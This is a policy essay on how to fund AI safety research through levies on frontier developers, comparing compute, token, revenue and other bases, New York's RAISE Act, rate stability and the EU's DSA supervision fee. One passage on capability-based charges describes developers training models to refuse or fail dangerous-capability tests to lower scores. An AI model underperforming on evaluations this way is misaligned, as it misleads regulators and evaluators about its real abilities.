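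A charge on inference rises with use, including some kinds of misuse, but it also falls on safety measures. If a developer runs a second model to monitor the first and this adds 10 percent to the compute, a charge per operation adds 10 percent to the levy, so a developer that skips the monitoring pays less. A charge on training has the same problem, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests takes compute too. Faivre and Cen worry in particular that some companies that adapt other firms' models might stop if the law taxed every form of training. A threshold as high as 10^26 operations would exempt most of them.

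Chips are easier to count than operations, because they are physical goods and a few companies make most of them. But Google designs its own chips and pays other companies to make them. A percentage charge on the price would probably cost Google less than it would cost a rival that buys finished chips from Nvidia, because Nvidia's price includes its profit. A university laboratory that studies AI safety would pay the same charge per chip as OpenAI. A chip may also run for years after its owner has paid the charge, so a developer with full data centres would pay almost nothing until it added or replaced chips. The research budget would therefore rise during building booms and fall sharply afterwards.

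Faivre and Cen also consider a charge on electricity, which utilities already meter. It would cover training and inference in any data centre, whoever owned the machines. But the bill would go to the data centre's operator, and somebody would still have to separate the electricity used for AI from the rest.

A fixed charge per operation has a further weakness, because developers keep finding ways to do the same thing with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the charge on that capability after t years is

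initial charge / 3^t.

A developer that would owe $9 million for a model today would owe $3 million for an equally capable one in a year and $1 million in two. To collect $9 million again, the legislature would have to raise the rate ninefold. Fixed thresholds weaken in the same way. A capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would be just as dangerous in two years but would take only about 3.3 × 10^25, well below New York's threshold.

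Total receipts would not necessarily fall. If developers put their savings into larger models and use four times as much compute each year, receipts grow sixteenfold in two years, even though the charge on the original capability falls to a ninth of its earlier level. The research budget would then depend on how much the industry plans to build, and companies that later copied a dangerous capability would pay far less for it than the company that first developed it.

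A cost-recovery fee avoids much of this. If the law fixes a budget of $100 million and divides it in proportion to compute, each company's bill depends only on its share of the total. If everyone's compute falls by the same factor, no bill changes. A company that becomes efficient faster than its rivals pays less, but this does little harm to the programme because the others make up the difference.

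### The objection to taxing an input

Economists have a broader objection to any charge on compute. Brian Albrecht, an economist, argues against a compute tax because it taxes an input, something companies use to produce something else. The theory goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than the inputs to production. Either tax makes people buy less of the finished service, but a tax on one input also makes companies produce it less efficiently.

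Suppose a company can produce a service with either $60 of compute and $40 of engineers' time, or $40 of compute and $65 of engineers' time. Without a tax, the company picks the first method, which costs $100. With a 30 percent tax on compute, the first method costs $118 and the second $117, so the company switches. The service now takes $105 of resources to produce instead of $100, and the government collects $12 instead of the $18 it expected. If a bank buys the service for use in its own work, the tax also becomes part of the bank's costs, and any tax on the bank's products applies on top of it.

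The objection is weaker against a research levy than against a large general tax, because the levy's rate could be low. At 1 percent, the first method would cost $100.60 and the second $105.40, so the company would not switch. As a rule of thumb, the waste a tax causes grows with the square of its rate, so a 1 percent levy would cause about one nine-hundredth of the waste of a 30 percent tax.

The theorem also leaves out external harm. If training very large models is dangerous, the reduction in training that a tax causes is partly a benefit. But this justifies a compute charge only to the extent that danger rises with compute, and GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that the two are closely linked. A legislature that only wants money for research would do less damage by charging revenue. Part of the same objection applies to revenue, since many of the developers' customers are businesses, but a revenue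 charge leaves each developer free to choose its own cheapest method of production.

### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues try to meet the input-tax objection by taxing tokens at the point of sale. The tax would be a percentage of the developer's bill, so at a rate of 10 percent, a developer would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged. Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt, and so would sales to businesses that use the tokens to make something else. A tax on final consumption suits their aim, which is to replace the public revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. In a research levy, the exemption for business customers would be a drawback, because a developer that sold only to other businesses would pay nothing, however capable its models were.

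Tokens are also an awkward unit because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that divides text into tokens, which differs between models. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates for different model families.

They expect some developers to cheat. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so a company could report the lowest count. It could also secretly substitute a cheap model for an expensive one, or misreport the number of reasoning tokens, which the customer never sees.

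Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages. The cloud company that hosts the model first compares the reported count with its own logs. If that fails, the auditor charges a standard amount for an average use of that type of model, a method borrowed from Norway. If that fails too, the developer must let an outside auditor see how the model generates its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now only the third would work. Companies would resist that stage most, because it could expose their trade secrets.

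The first stage depends on the cloud company to check the developer independently. Google, however, hosts its own models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that is both developer and host, so the company would be checking its own tax return. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has no outside host. To find such businesses, they suggest research into monitoring the chips themselves and into an international register of advanced GPUs.

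Much of this seems unnecessary for a percentage charge. If the tax is 10 percent of what the customer pays, it can be calculated from the invoice without counting tokens. The count matters if the charge is a fixed sum per token, or if a monthly subscription covers many services and somebody must work out how much of it is for AI.

The same distinction weakens their main argument against a compute tax. They argue that if a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a charge per operation falls by half while the token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but a percentage tax also falls if competition forces the developer to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. Their proposal is close to a sales tax on AI services, with most of the strengths and weaknesses of a revenue levy. Casar's bill allows for this overlap by charging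 only the larger of the two taxes.

Any tax on tokens misses the training of new models, as Faivre and Cen point out, and gives companies a reason to develop models in-house instead of paying for someone else's. It would also raise costs for outside safety researchers, who often pay to query the closed models they study. A refund for researchers would solve that problem cheaply, since they are a small part of the market. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a compute tax, which would cover training but require two systems of measurement.

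### Parameters and capabilities

The simplest measure of a model's scale is its parameter count, the number of internal values it learns in training. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active at a time because each token passes through just a few of the model's many parts. At the same rate per parameter, a charge on total parameters would be about 21 times as high as a charge on active parameters.

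The ambiguity carries over into estimates of compute. A common approximation for the operations used in training is

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

If Mistral had trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, an invented figure, the estimate would be about 8.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of New York's threshold. An official who mistakenly used the total parameter count would get 1.9 × 10^26 and conclude that the law covered the model.

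Developers could easily adjust either their total or active parameter count. A charge on total parameters would favour smaller models trained for longer, while a charge on active parameters would favour models with more parts that use fewer of them at a time. A company can also use distillation to train a small model on a large model's output and keep much of the larger model's ability. Faivre and Cen call thresholds based on compute or parameters "brittle" because companies can restructure around them.

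A capability score would come closer to measuring danger. A levy board could, for example, charge more for a model that did well on the Virology Capabilities Test. But unlike tonnes of rice, test scores provide no natural basis for setting a rate, such as how many dollars to add when a score rises from 40 to 50 percent. Scores also stop rising once models can answer nearly every question, even if the danger keeps increasing.

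A developer could also lower its score without making its model any safer, by training the model to refuse the test questions or get them wrong, or by submitting an older version. For general ability, a board could counter this by using the results that companies publish, since a developer that understated them would hurt its own marketing. But developers don't advertise a model's ability to make viruses, which is the kind of ability a board would most want to measure for a safety levy.

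Charging by score would also damage the research the levy funds. If finding a dangerous ability added several million dollars to a developer's levy, the developer would have another reason to keep evaluators out. Faivre and Cen consider the opposite arrangement, in which a company pays less if its system does well on a safety benchmark, and see a similar danger that firms would pass the test while doing little about the underlying risk.

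A threshold could instead move with the best current model, so that legislators would not have to keep revising it. The law might cover any model that took at least a tenth as much compute to train as the largest one, or any model within a certain distance of the top score. But older models would drop out of the levy while remaining just as dangerous, since a model that can help somebody make a pathogen can still do so after a rival releases a better one.

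A moving threshold also depends on figures that competitors keep secret, because the best model may be unreleased. Companies behind the leader could aim to stay just below the threshold. Under a cost-recovery fee, the leader would gain by hiding its best model, because a lower threshold would leave more rivals sharing the cost.

### What New York chose

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses both compute and revenue, and it makes developers pay. The definitions in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 relied on compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs to train, or one distilled from another frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. A large developer was a company that had spent over $100 million in total on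 compute to train frontier models.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill dealt with large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She negotiated changes. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

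New York's amendment, Senate bill S. 8828, keeps 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model but drops the cost tests and the separate rule for distilled models. A large frontier developer is now one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

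Counting affiliates stops a large group from keeping its AI subsidiary below the revenue threshold. It also makes the revenue test irrelevant for Google and Meta, whose other businesses put them far above the threshold. The amendment removed coverage of companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. At the end of October 2026, two legislators, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, introduced a bill to close that gap. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including well-funded companies without public products. State-licensed examiners would check developers' safety practices, and the state could limit the compute that developers use for training. Officials would have to measure compute to enforce such a limit, which would produce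 some of the records that a compute levy now lacks.

A levy could also be charged on development spending. This spending appears in a company's accounts, and unlike profit, it rises when a developer expands. The levy would also reach companies without customers. Koivula and Tlaie chose a similar base, capital spending on general-purpose AI, for their voluntary fund. The main fault of using development spending is that it includes the salaries of a developer's own safety researchers. If the law let companies deduct safety work, they would relabel a good deal of other engineering as safety work.

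The RAISE Act's charge is a cost-recovery fee. Large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Under S. 8828, a large developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the state can also impose a penalty equal to the assessment owed. But the bill does not define "pro rata". The office that administers the act, a new part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules. By late November 2026, it had opened a registration portal and told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from that time, mentions the payments but gives no method for dividing them, and no published rule on this is known.

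The choice could matter a great deal. Suppose that the office costs $10 million a year and that three invented companies share the bill:

| Developer | Equal shares | By group revenue | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate ($400 billion in revenue, $10 billion of it from AI) | $3.33 million | $9.28 million | $2.44 million |
| Specialist ($30 billion, all from AI) | $3.33 million | $0.70 million | $7.32 million |
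| Newcomer ($1 billion, all from AI) | $3.33 million | $0.02 million | $0.24 million |

Splitting the levy in proportion to group revenue would be easiest for the office, which already needs that figure to decide who is a large developer. The specialist would then pay less than a tenth of what it would owe if the levy were split by AI revenue. None of these companies would notice the difference if the levy funded an office budget in the low millions, but they probably would if it funded a research programme costing hundreds of millions.

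The assessment pays for the oversight office, not research. New York does have a research programme, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review developers' safety frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The office might recover the cost of the reviews from developers as an expense of administering the act. Open-ended research would be much harder to count as such an expense, and a levy to fund it would need a new statute.

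A research levy could reasonably follow New York in using compute to decide who pays, as long as someone keeps the threshold up to date. It could then divide the bill among those developers according to their AI revenue. The law would have to count what final customers pay, add a standard value for models that a company uses in its own products, and set a minimum payment for frontier developers with few sales. The minimum could rise with development spending, so that a company with billions to spend on training would pay more than a small one.

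| Base | Can an auditor measure it? | Is it hard to avoid? | Is it related to risk? | Is it stable? | Does it spare safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | Yes | Yes | Barely | Fairly | Yes |
| AI revenue | Easily for specialists; needs special rules inside groups | Fairly | Loosely; misses free and internal models | Fairly, but grows fast | Yes |
| Profit | Yes, with disputes over AI's share | No | No | No; often negative | Yes |
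| Development spending | Yes | Fairly | Fairly well | Follows investment | Only with a deduction |
| Training compute | Only from developers' or cloud companies' records | Fairly | Fairly well, but less each year | No | No |
| Inference compute | As for training | No, if companies run models themselves | Follows use | No | No; charges for monitoring |
| Chip purchases | Yes | Fairly, but less so for companies that design their own | Loosely | No | Only with an exemption |
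| Tokens | From invoices; counts are unreliable | No, if companies run models themselves | Follows use; misses training | Depends on whether the charge is per token or a percentage | Only with a refund |
| Parameters | Ambiguous, and secret for closed models | No | Poorly | No | Mostly |
| Capability scores | Only if developers cooperate | No | Closely | No; scores reach a ceiling | No; discourages testing |

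## Setting the rate when revenue multiplies within a year

A legislature that charges developers by AI revenue still has to decide how much to collect. It can fix a percentage, so that

research budget = rate × total revenue,

or it can fix the budget, as in a cost-recovery fee, so that

rate = research budget / total revenue.

The choice between the two formulas would hardly matter from year to year for the American health insurance fee, because the number of insured people changes slowly. But the formulas soon give very different results when applied to frontier AI.

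OpenAI started 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic started the year with $9 billion, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by July and that OpenAI was at almost $50 billion in September. The companies' combined annualized revenue therefore rose from $29 billion to about $115 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent would have raised $29 million a year at the start of 2026 and about $115 million a year by September. A fixed annual budget of $50 million would have cost the companies 0.17 percent of their revenue at the start of the year and 0.04 percent nine months later.

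If the levy is a percentage of revenue, research funding rises and falls with the industry. A fixed budget keeps funding steady, and in a boom the payers have little to complain about because their rate keeps falling. But the research then shrinks relative to the industry it is supposed to make safer, and somebody has to persuade the legislature to raise the budget. Rising compute costs would also reduce what the same $50 million could buy.

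A statute should not base the levy on annualized revenue, which often means one month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI had earlier told investors that its September figure was approaching $70 billion. A different way of counting produced a figure about $20 billion lower, which would reduce a 0.1 percent levy by $20 million a year. Reuters' source said the higher figure was mainly an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales through cloud companies.

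Quarterly accounts are a better guide. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Four times the two companies' combined third-quarter revenue is $108 billion, fairly close to the annualized total.

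### Paying on last year's revenue

A company knows its revenue for a year only after the year ends, so a levy would normally use the previous year's figure. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At 0.1 percent of 2025 revenue, the company would have paid $4.6 million in 2026, about 0.01 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of that year.

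If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches its revenue in the third, its total for the year will be about $50 billion and its payment in 2027 will be $50 million. The payment would rise elevenfold even though quarterly revenue had stopped growing in September.

The delay lets the research body know its income before it has to commit the money, but it hurts the company in a downturn. If Anthropic's revenue halved to $25 billion in 2027, the company would still owe $50 million, or 0.2 percent of that year's revenue. Quarterly instalments based on current revenue would fix this, but the research body would no longer know its income in advance.

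### A slump, a training pause or a merger

Revenue growth has already slowed. When Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion, MediaPost described it as doubling roughly every six weeks, a pace that would multiply it about 400 times in a year. By the third quarter, revenue was growing 47 percent a quarter. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, the same level as in September and almost 20 percent below its internal target.

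Revenue could also fall quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based charges, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the total in the first nine months of 2026. If those five halved their spending, a percentage levy on Anthropic would raise about an eighth less. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, while usage grew. They would have reduced the proceeds of a revenue levy by the same proportion.

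Multi-year grants make a drop in income much worse for researchers. Suppose a research body has an income of $90 million and each year awards three-year grants that cost $30 million a year. In any year, it is paying for three sets of grants. If its income falls by a third, to $60 million, the two older sets use all of it and the body cannot make any new awards.

A sudden rise in income also causes trouble. If income goes up by a third to $120 million and stays there, the body can award new grants costing $60 million a year, twice the usual amount. In each of the next two years, it will have only $30 million for new grants because it is still paying for those. When they end, the cycle starts again. A researcher's chance of getting a grant would depend heavily on the year she applied.

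A pause in training would end the income from a levy on training compute. A revenue levy would still raise money from sales of existing models, at least until customers moved to newer ones elsewhere. This is an advantage because a pause may be the best time to do safety research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for using the time gained from slower development in this way.

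A merger would leave the proceeds of a percentage levy about the same, except for the levy on any sales the two companies used to make to each other. A merger would matter more if each company paid an equal share or if the law capped each company's payment. If five companies split $50 million equally and two of them merge, the merged company pays $12.5 million instead of $20 million, and each of the others pays $2.5 million more. The law could prevent this by splitting the bill in proportion to revenue and applying any cap to the total bill instead of to each company's payment.

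### How fast a research field can grow

The jump from $29 million to $115 million would be a problem even if it lasted. Suppose one researcher costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. The levy would pay for about 70 researchers at the start of 2026 and almost 290 by the autumn. The research body would have to find more than 200 additional people who could do the work, and enough experienced scientists to supervise them and judge their proposals.

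A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend in a year without a large fall in quality. No official count of AI safety researchers exists, so the evidence has to come from recent grant rounds. The 11 awards in the AI Safety Fund's second round, chosen from more than 100 proposals, averaged $470,000. At that size, funding a hundred proposals would have cost about $47 million. The levy at its autumn level could have paid for all of them twice over, whatever their quality.

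That comparison probably understates what the field could use. A small fund with narrow topics doesn't attract everyone, and a permanent programme would draw in machine-learning researchers who now work on other things. An award rate of about one in ten also suggests that some good proposals went unfunded. The UK's Alignment Project found some 60 projects to support, at about £450,000 each. The field could therefore very likely absorb tens of millions of dollars a year more than these funds provide, but it is much less certain that it could absorb hundreds of millions within a year.

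When fast growth in research funding ends, grants can become harder to win, as happened in American medical research after 2003. Congress had roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, from about $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. The increases then almost stopped. Universities had built laboratories and hired scientists, expecting more grants. Those scientists kept applying, while much of the NIH budget was already committed to earlier awards. The success rate for research project grants fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006.

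The NIH budget had grown by about 15 percent a year, while revenue from a 0.1 percent levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would have roughly quadrupled in nine months. AI safety is a far smaller field, so the same percentage growth means fewer new people and may be easier to manage. But the field also has fewer senior researchers to train them. And a young scientist who changes fields for a three-year grant needs some assurance that another grant will follow.

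### How much would be worth spending

How much society should be willing to pay is a separate question from how much a field can absorb this year. The economist Charles Jones addresses the first question in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025). He models society as one person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Spending more on reducing the risk means consuming less now but having a better chance of staying alive. In the main version of the model, the person cares only about people who are already alive.

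The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which is $10 million divided by what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three values gives 1.8 percent, so society should spend nearly 1.8 percent of GDP to reduce the risk.

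In his full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year until the risk arrives.

Because all these numbers are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 percent.

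| Version of the model | Runs in which spending at least 1% of GDP is best | Runs in which spending nothing is best |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| With some weight on future generations | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| With a risk of up to 10% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Very few runs fall between zero and 1 percent of GDP. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore move the best level of spending from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars. Jones calculates that it would be zero if spending were one-fifth as effective as in his baseline.

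The main objection is that he has no evidence on how effective safety research is. He assumes that spending a year's GDP on it would eliminate somewhere from 0 to 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk, and the figure for the first $100 million could be very different from the average over trillions.

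The draft, which Jones calls preliminary, may also contain an arithmetic error. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, less than a third of its cost. Yet optimal spending in the model is more than a year and a half's GDP over the decade. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If so, its percentages are too high.

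They would be of little use for setting a levy anyway, because one percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, or two and a half times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A programme of realistic size is much easier to justify. Spending $100 million a year for ten years would cost about $3 per American in total. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by about 3 in 10 million. That is about 1/17,000 of the 0.5 percentage points of risk that Jones assumes money can remove. Nobody knows whether research would achieve even that, but anyone who takes a 1 percent risk seriously should find it worth trying. For a programme of this size, absorptive capacity is the more useful guide to the budget.

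On the last page of his paper, Jones notes that the AI labs' actions have huge effects on others, then raises his question about a GPU tax. His model cannot be used to answer that question because it has no developer to tax. A single person in the model both pays for the research and benefits from it.

### Keeping the budget steady

A multi-year average would soften the jumps. The table shows what Anthropic would pay at 0.1 percent under three rules, assuming its revenue stays at its third-quarter 2026 level.

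| Year of payment | On the previous year's revenue | On the average of the previous three years | On the previous year's revenue, with increases capped at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.6 million | $1.7 million | $4.6 million |
| 2027 | $50.2 million | $18.4 million | $6.9 million |
| 2028 | $67.8 million | $40.9 million | $10.3 million |
| 2029 | $67.8 million | $62.0 million | $15.5 million |
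| 2030 | $67.8 million | $67.8 million | $23.2 million |

The average spreads the increase over several years. It would also spread a decrease, so if revenue halved for one year after a stable period, the next payment would fall by only a sixth. Its weakness is that a company that has just become large would pay very little.

The cap on increases works badly here because it starts from a low payment. A cap is more sensible for a planned budget. A programme that started at $50 million and grew by 30 percent a year would reach $110 million in three years. That is twice the pace of the NIH expansion, but researchers would know about the growth in advance.

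A reserve protects grants that the body has already awarded. In the example with three-year grants and a $90 million budget, the payments still owed at the end of each year also total $90 million, so a reserve equal to one year's spending would cover them even if all income stopped. The body could build the reserve during a boom by saving whatever it could not spend well. The earmark would have to cover the reserve as well as the annual proceeds, because a legislature short of money might otherwise divert a large unspent balance.

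An endowment would go further by investing the money and spending only the returns. To spend $50 million a year at a 4 percent return, it would need $1.25 billion, or about eleven years of proceeds from a 0.1 percent levy on $115 billion in annual revenue. A one-time charge of 1.1 percent of that revenue would raise about the same amount.

Saving has a drawback if the danger is near. Gan models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research to make its models more capable, over the 18 months in which AI comes to surpass the best human experts. In most of the cases he considers, the developer should do more safety research relative to customer use early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. In one scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers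 it to 51 percent. These figures depend on the scenario and concern a company's compute, not grants to outside researchers. But the reason for acting early applies to grants too, and it counts against both a permanent endowment and a percentage levy that raises most of its money late. A reserve that the body must spend within, say, ten years would fit better.

Whatever the formula, the law needs a schedule for revising it, and a review every five years would be far too slow. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, so a levy meant to raise $1 million from the company that year would have needed a rate of 2.4 percent. The same rate would raise $1.2 billion on the company's likely revenue for 2026.

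The Gas Research Institute's surcharge is a useful precedent because the rate changed with a budget that a regulator approved. For AI, a public body could approve a research budget each year based on what the field could use, and divide the cost among developers in proportion to their revenue. The statute could limit the annual increase and set a maximum rate, such as 0.2 percent. If the developers' combined revenue fell below $25 billion, a $50 million budget would require a rate above that maximum, and the reserve would have to cover the difference.

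## Charging companies that sell worldwide

If Anthropic's revenue continued at its pace from the third quarter of 2026, the company would owe about $68 million a year under a levy of 0.1 percent on worldwide revenue. A country with 3 percent of Anthropic's sales would collect only about $2 million a year if it charged the same rate on those sales alone. Every government therefore has a reason to prefer the worldwide base.

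Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year worldwide and ten countries each charge 0.1 percent of that revenue. The developer pays $500 million, because every dollar is charged ten times. If each country charges only sales to its own residents, the ten levies total at most $50 million.

A small country that charged a levy on worldwide revenue might also lose access to the product. If the same developer sells $200 million a year there and keeps 20 percent as profit, it would earn $40 million from that market but owe a $50 million levy, so it would do better to leave. A levy on domestic sales would cost it $200,000.

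The country where a developer has its headquarters is in a stronger position. The United States could charge OpenAI and Anthropic on their worldwide sales, and they could avoid the levy only by becoming foreign companies. American tax law already makes that difficult by treating a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80 percent of it, and a levy could use the same rule. Foreign developers would pay nothing unless the law also charged their American sales.

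A developer can't avoid a levy on domestic sales by moving its headquarters, because the levy depends on where the customer is. For value-added tax, European sellers of digital services establish the customer's location from evidence such as a billing address and the country of the customer's bank. Large business customers are harder to locate, because a German carmaker may buy through an Irish subsidiary for engineers in Spain. If Ireland uses the billing address and Spain uses the place where the engineers work, both countries will charge the levy on the same sale.

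A levy on domestic activity, such as training runs or data centres inside the country, avoids that overlap because each operation happens in one place. But it is the easiest kind of levy to escape by moving. Customers neither know nor care where a company trained its model, and a developer that trained abroad would owe nothing however much it sold in the country. If the rate were low, few developers would move to escape it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour changes its annual electricity bill by about $88 million. A levy of a few million dollars would affect the choice of site mainly when two sites were otherwise about equal.

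| Base | Who escapes | Can two countries charge the same dollar? |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue of companies based in the country | Foreign developers; domestic ones that manage to leave | Yes, if another country charges sales |
| Worldwide revenue of every company that sells there | Companies that withdraw from the market; free models | Yes, once for each country that does it |
| Domestic sales | Free models; sales to customers elsewhere | Only if they locate a sale differently |
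| Domestic activity | Developers that train and run models abroad | No, unless another country charges the resulting sales |

Foreign developers of downloadable models are hard to charge under any levy base. DeepSeek or Alibaba could release a model in China that thousands of American companies then run on their own machines, with no sale or training in the United States. The beef levy covers foreign producers by charging importers, but a downloaded file does not pass through customs. A levy on domestic sales could apply to cloud companies that sell access to the model, which are the nearest equivalent to importers, but companies that host the model for themselves would still pay nothing.

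A government can remove double charging by giving a credit. If the United States charged Anthropic 0.1 percent of worldwide revenue and let it subtract similar levies paid abroad from what it owed, the company would pay 0.1 percent in total as long as no foreign rate was higher. But each dollar credited would go to another country's research budget instead of the American one. Existing tax treaties would not help much because they mostly cover taxes on income, not charges on revenue.

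Countries can also free-ride on one another. If Britain pays for a better test of dangerous abilities and publishes it, France gets the test too. A country with 3 percent of the market and no developers of its own might decide that its $2 million would make little difference and leave the job to others. Growers face the same temptation under a farm levy, but their government can make them all pay.

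### The EU's fee on very large platforms

The closest existing equivalent is the fee that the European Union charges large online services to cover the cost of supervising them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them. Most of the companies that own these services are American or Chinese. The fee doesn't fund research, but it shows how a government can divide a budget among a few companies that earn most of their money elsewhere.

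The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets the rules. Each year the Commission estimates the following year's supervision costs and divides them among the designated services according to their average monthly users in the EU, with a reduction for services designated for only part of the year. No provider pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year, or of its group's profit if it belongs to a group with consolidated accounts. The Commission then divides any amount above a provider's cap among the providers still below theirs, and repeats this until it has allocated the whole budget.

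In this design, the worldwide figure only caps what each company pays. The EU divides its own costs among companies based on their users in the EU, so other governments could copy the method without charging for the same thing twice.

The cap has a large effect on who pays. Suppose that the budget is €55 million and that there are three providers:

| Provider | Share of users | Worldwide profit | Fee by users alone | Cap | Fee after the cap |
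|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €120 billion | €27.5 million | €60 million | €50 million |
| B | 25% | €10 billion | €13.75 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| C | 25% | Loss | €13.75 million | €0 | €0 |

Provider A has half the users but pays 91 percent of the bill. Before the rules were final, CCIA (2023), a trade association of technology companies, objected that services should not have to pay the amounts above other services' caps. The Commission kept the rule. According to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025), Meta similarly complained in 2025 that loss-making companies pay nothing, even if they have vast numbers of users, and profitable ones make up the difference.

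The sums are small. The Commission charged the platforms €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for its work in 2025, which cost €42.56 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It hired 80 people in 2025 but later than planned, so it spent €8.1 million less on staff than forecast. It also spent €7.6 million less on everything else. The Commission will deduct the surplus from its estimate for 2027. A research body would do better to keep such a surplus in reserve, because otherwise hiring researchers late would lower the next bill and leave less money for when they arrived.

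Very little of the €42.56 million was spent on anything like research. The Commission's centre for studying algorithms received €1 million for scientific support to investigations. Preparing to give researchers access to platforms' data cost €10,000.

In 2025 the Commission charged providers €54.8 million for the costs of 2026, and all of them paid by the 31 December deadline. Late payers owe interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's rate. The Commission can bill a company within its jurisdiction even when the parent company is based elsewhere. For example, it sent TikTok's bill to TikTok Technology Ltd in Dublin, with a copy to ByteDance, which controls the group.

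### Paying and suing

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, for 2023, in the EU General Court and won in September 2025. The *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) in TikTok's case explains why. The Commission had estimated user numbers with data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of using the companies' reported figures, because the companies counted users in different ways and some kept their methods confidential. It attached its estimation method to each company's bill.

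The court accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every company and use outside data, but it objected to the type of legal act the Commission had used. The DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the Council can then object to it. An annex to a fee decision does not go through that scrutiny. The court held that the way of counting users was an essential part of the calculation, so it annulled the decisions.

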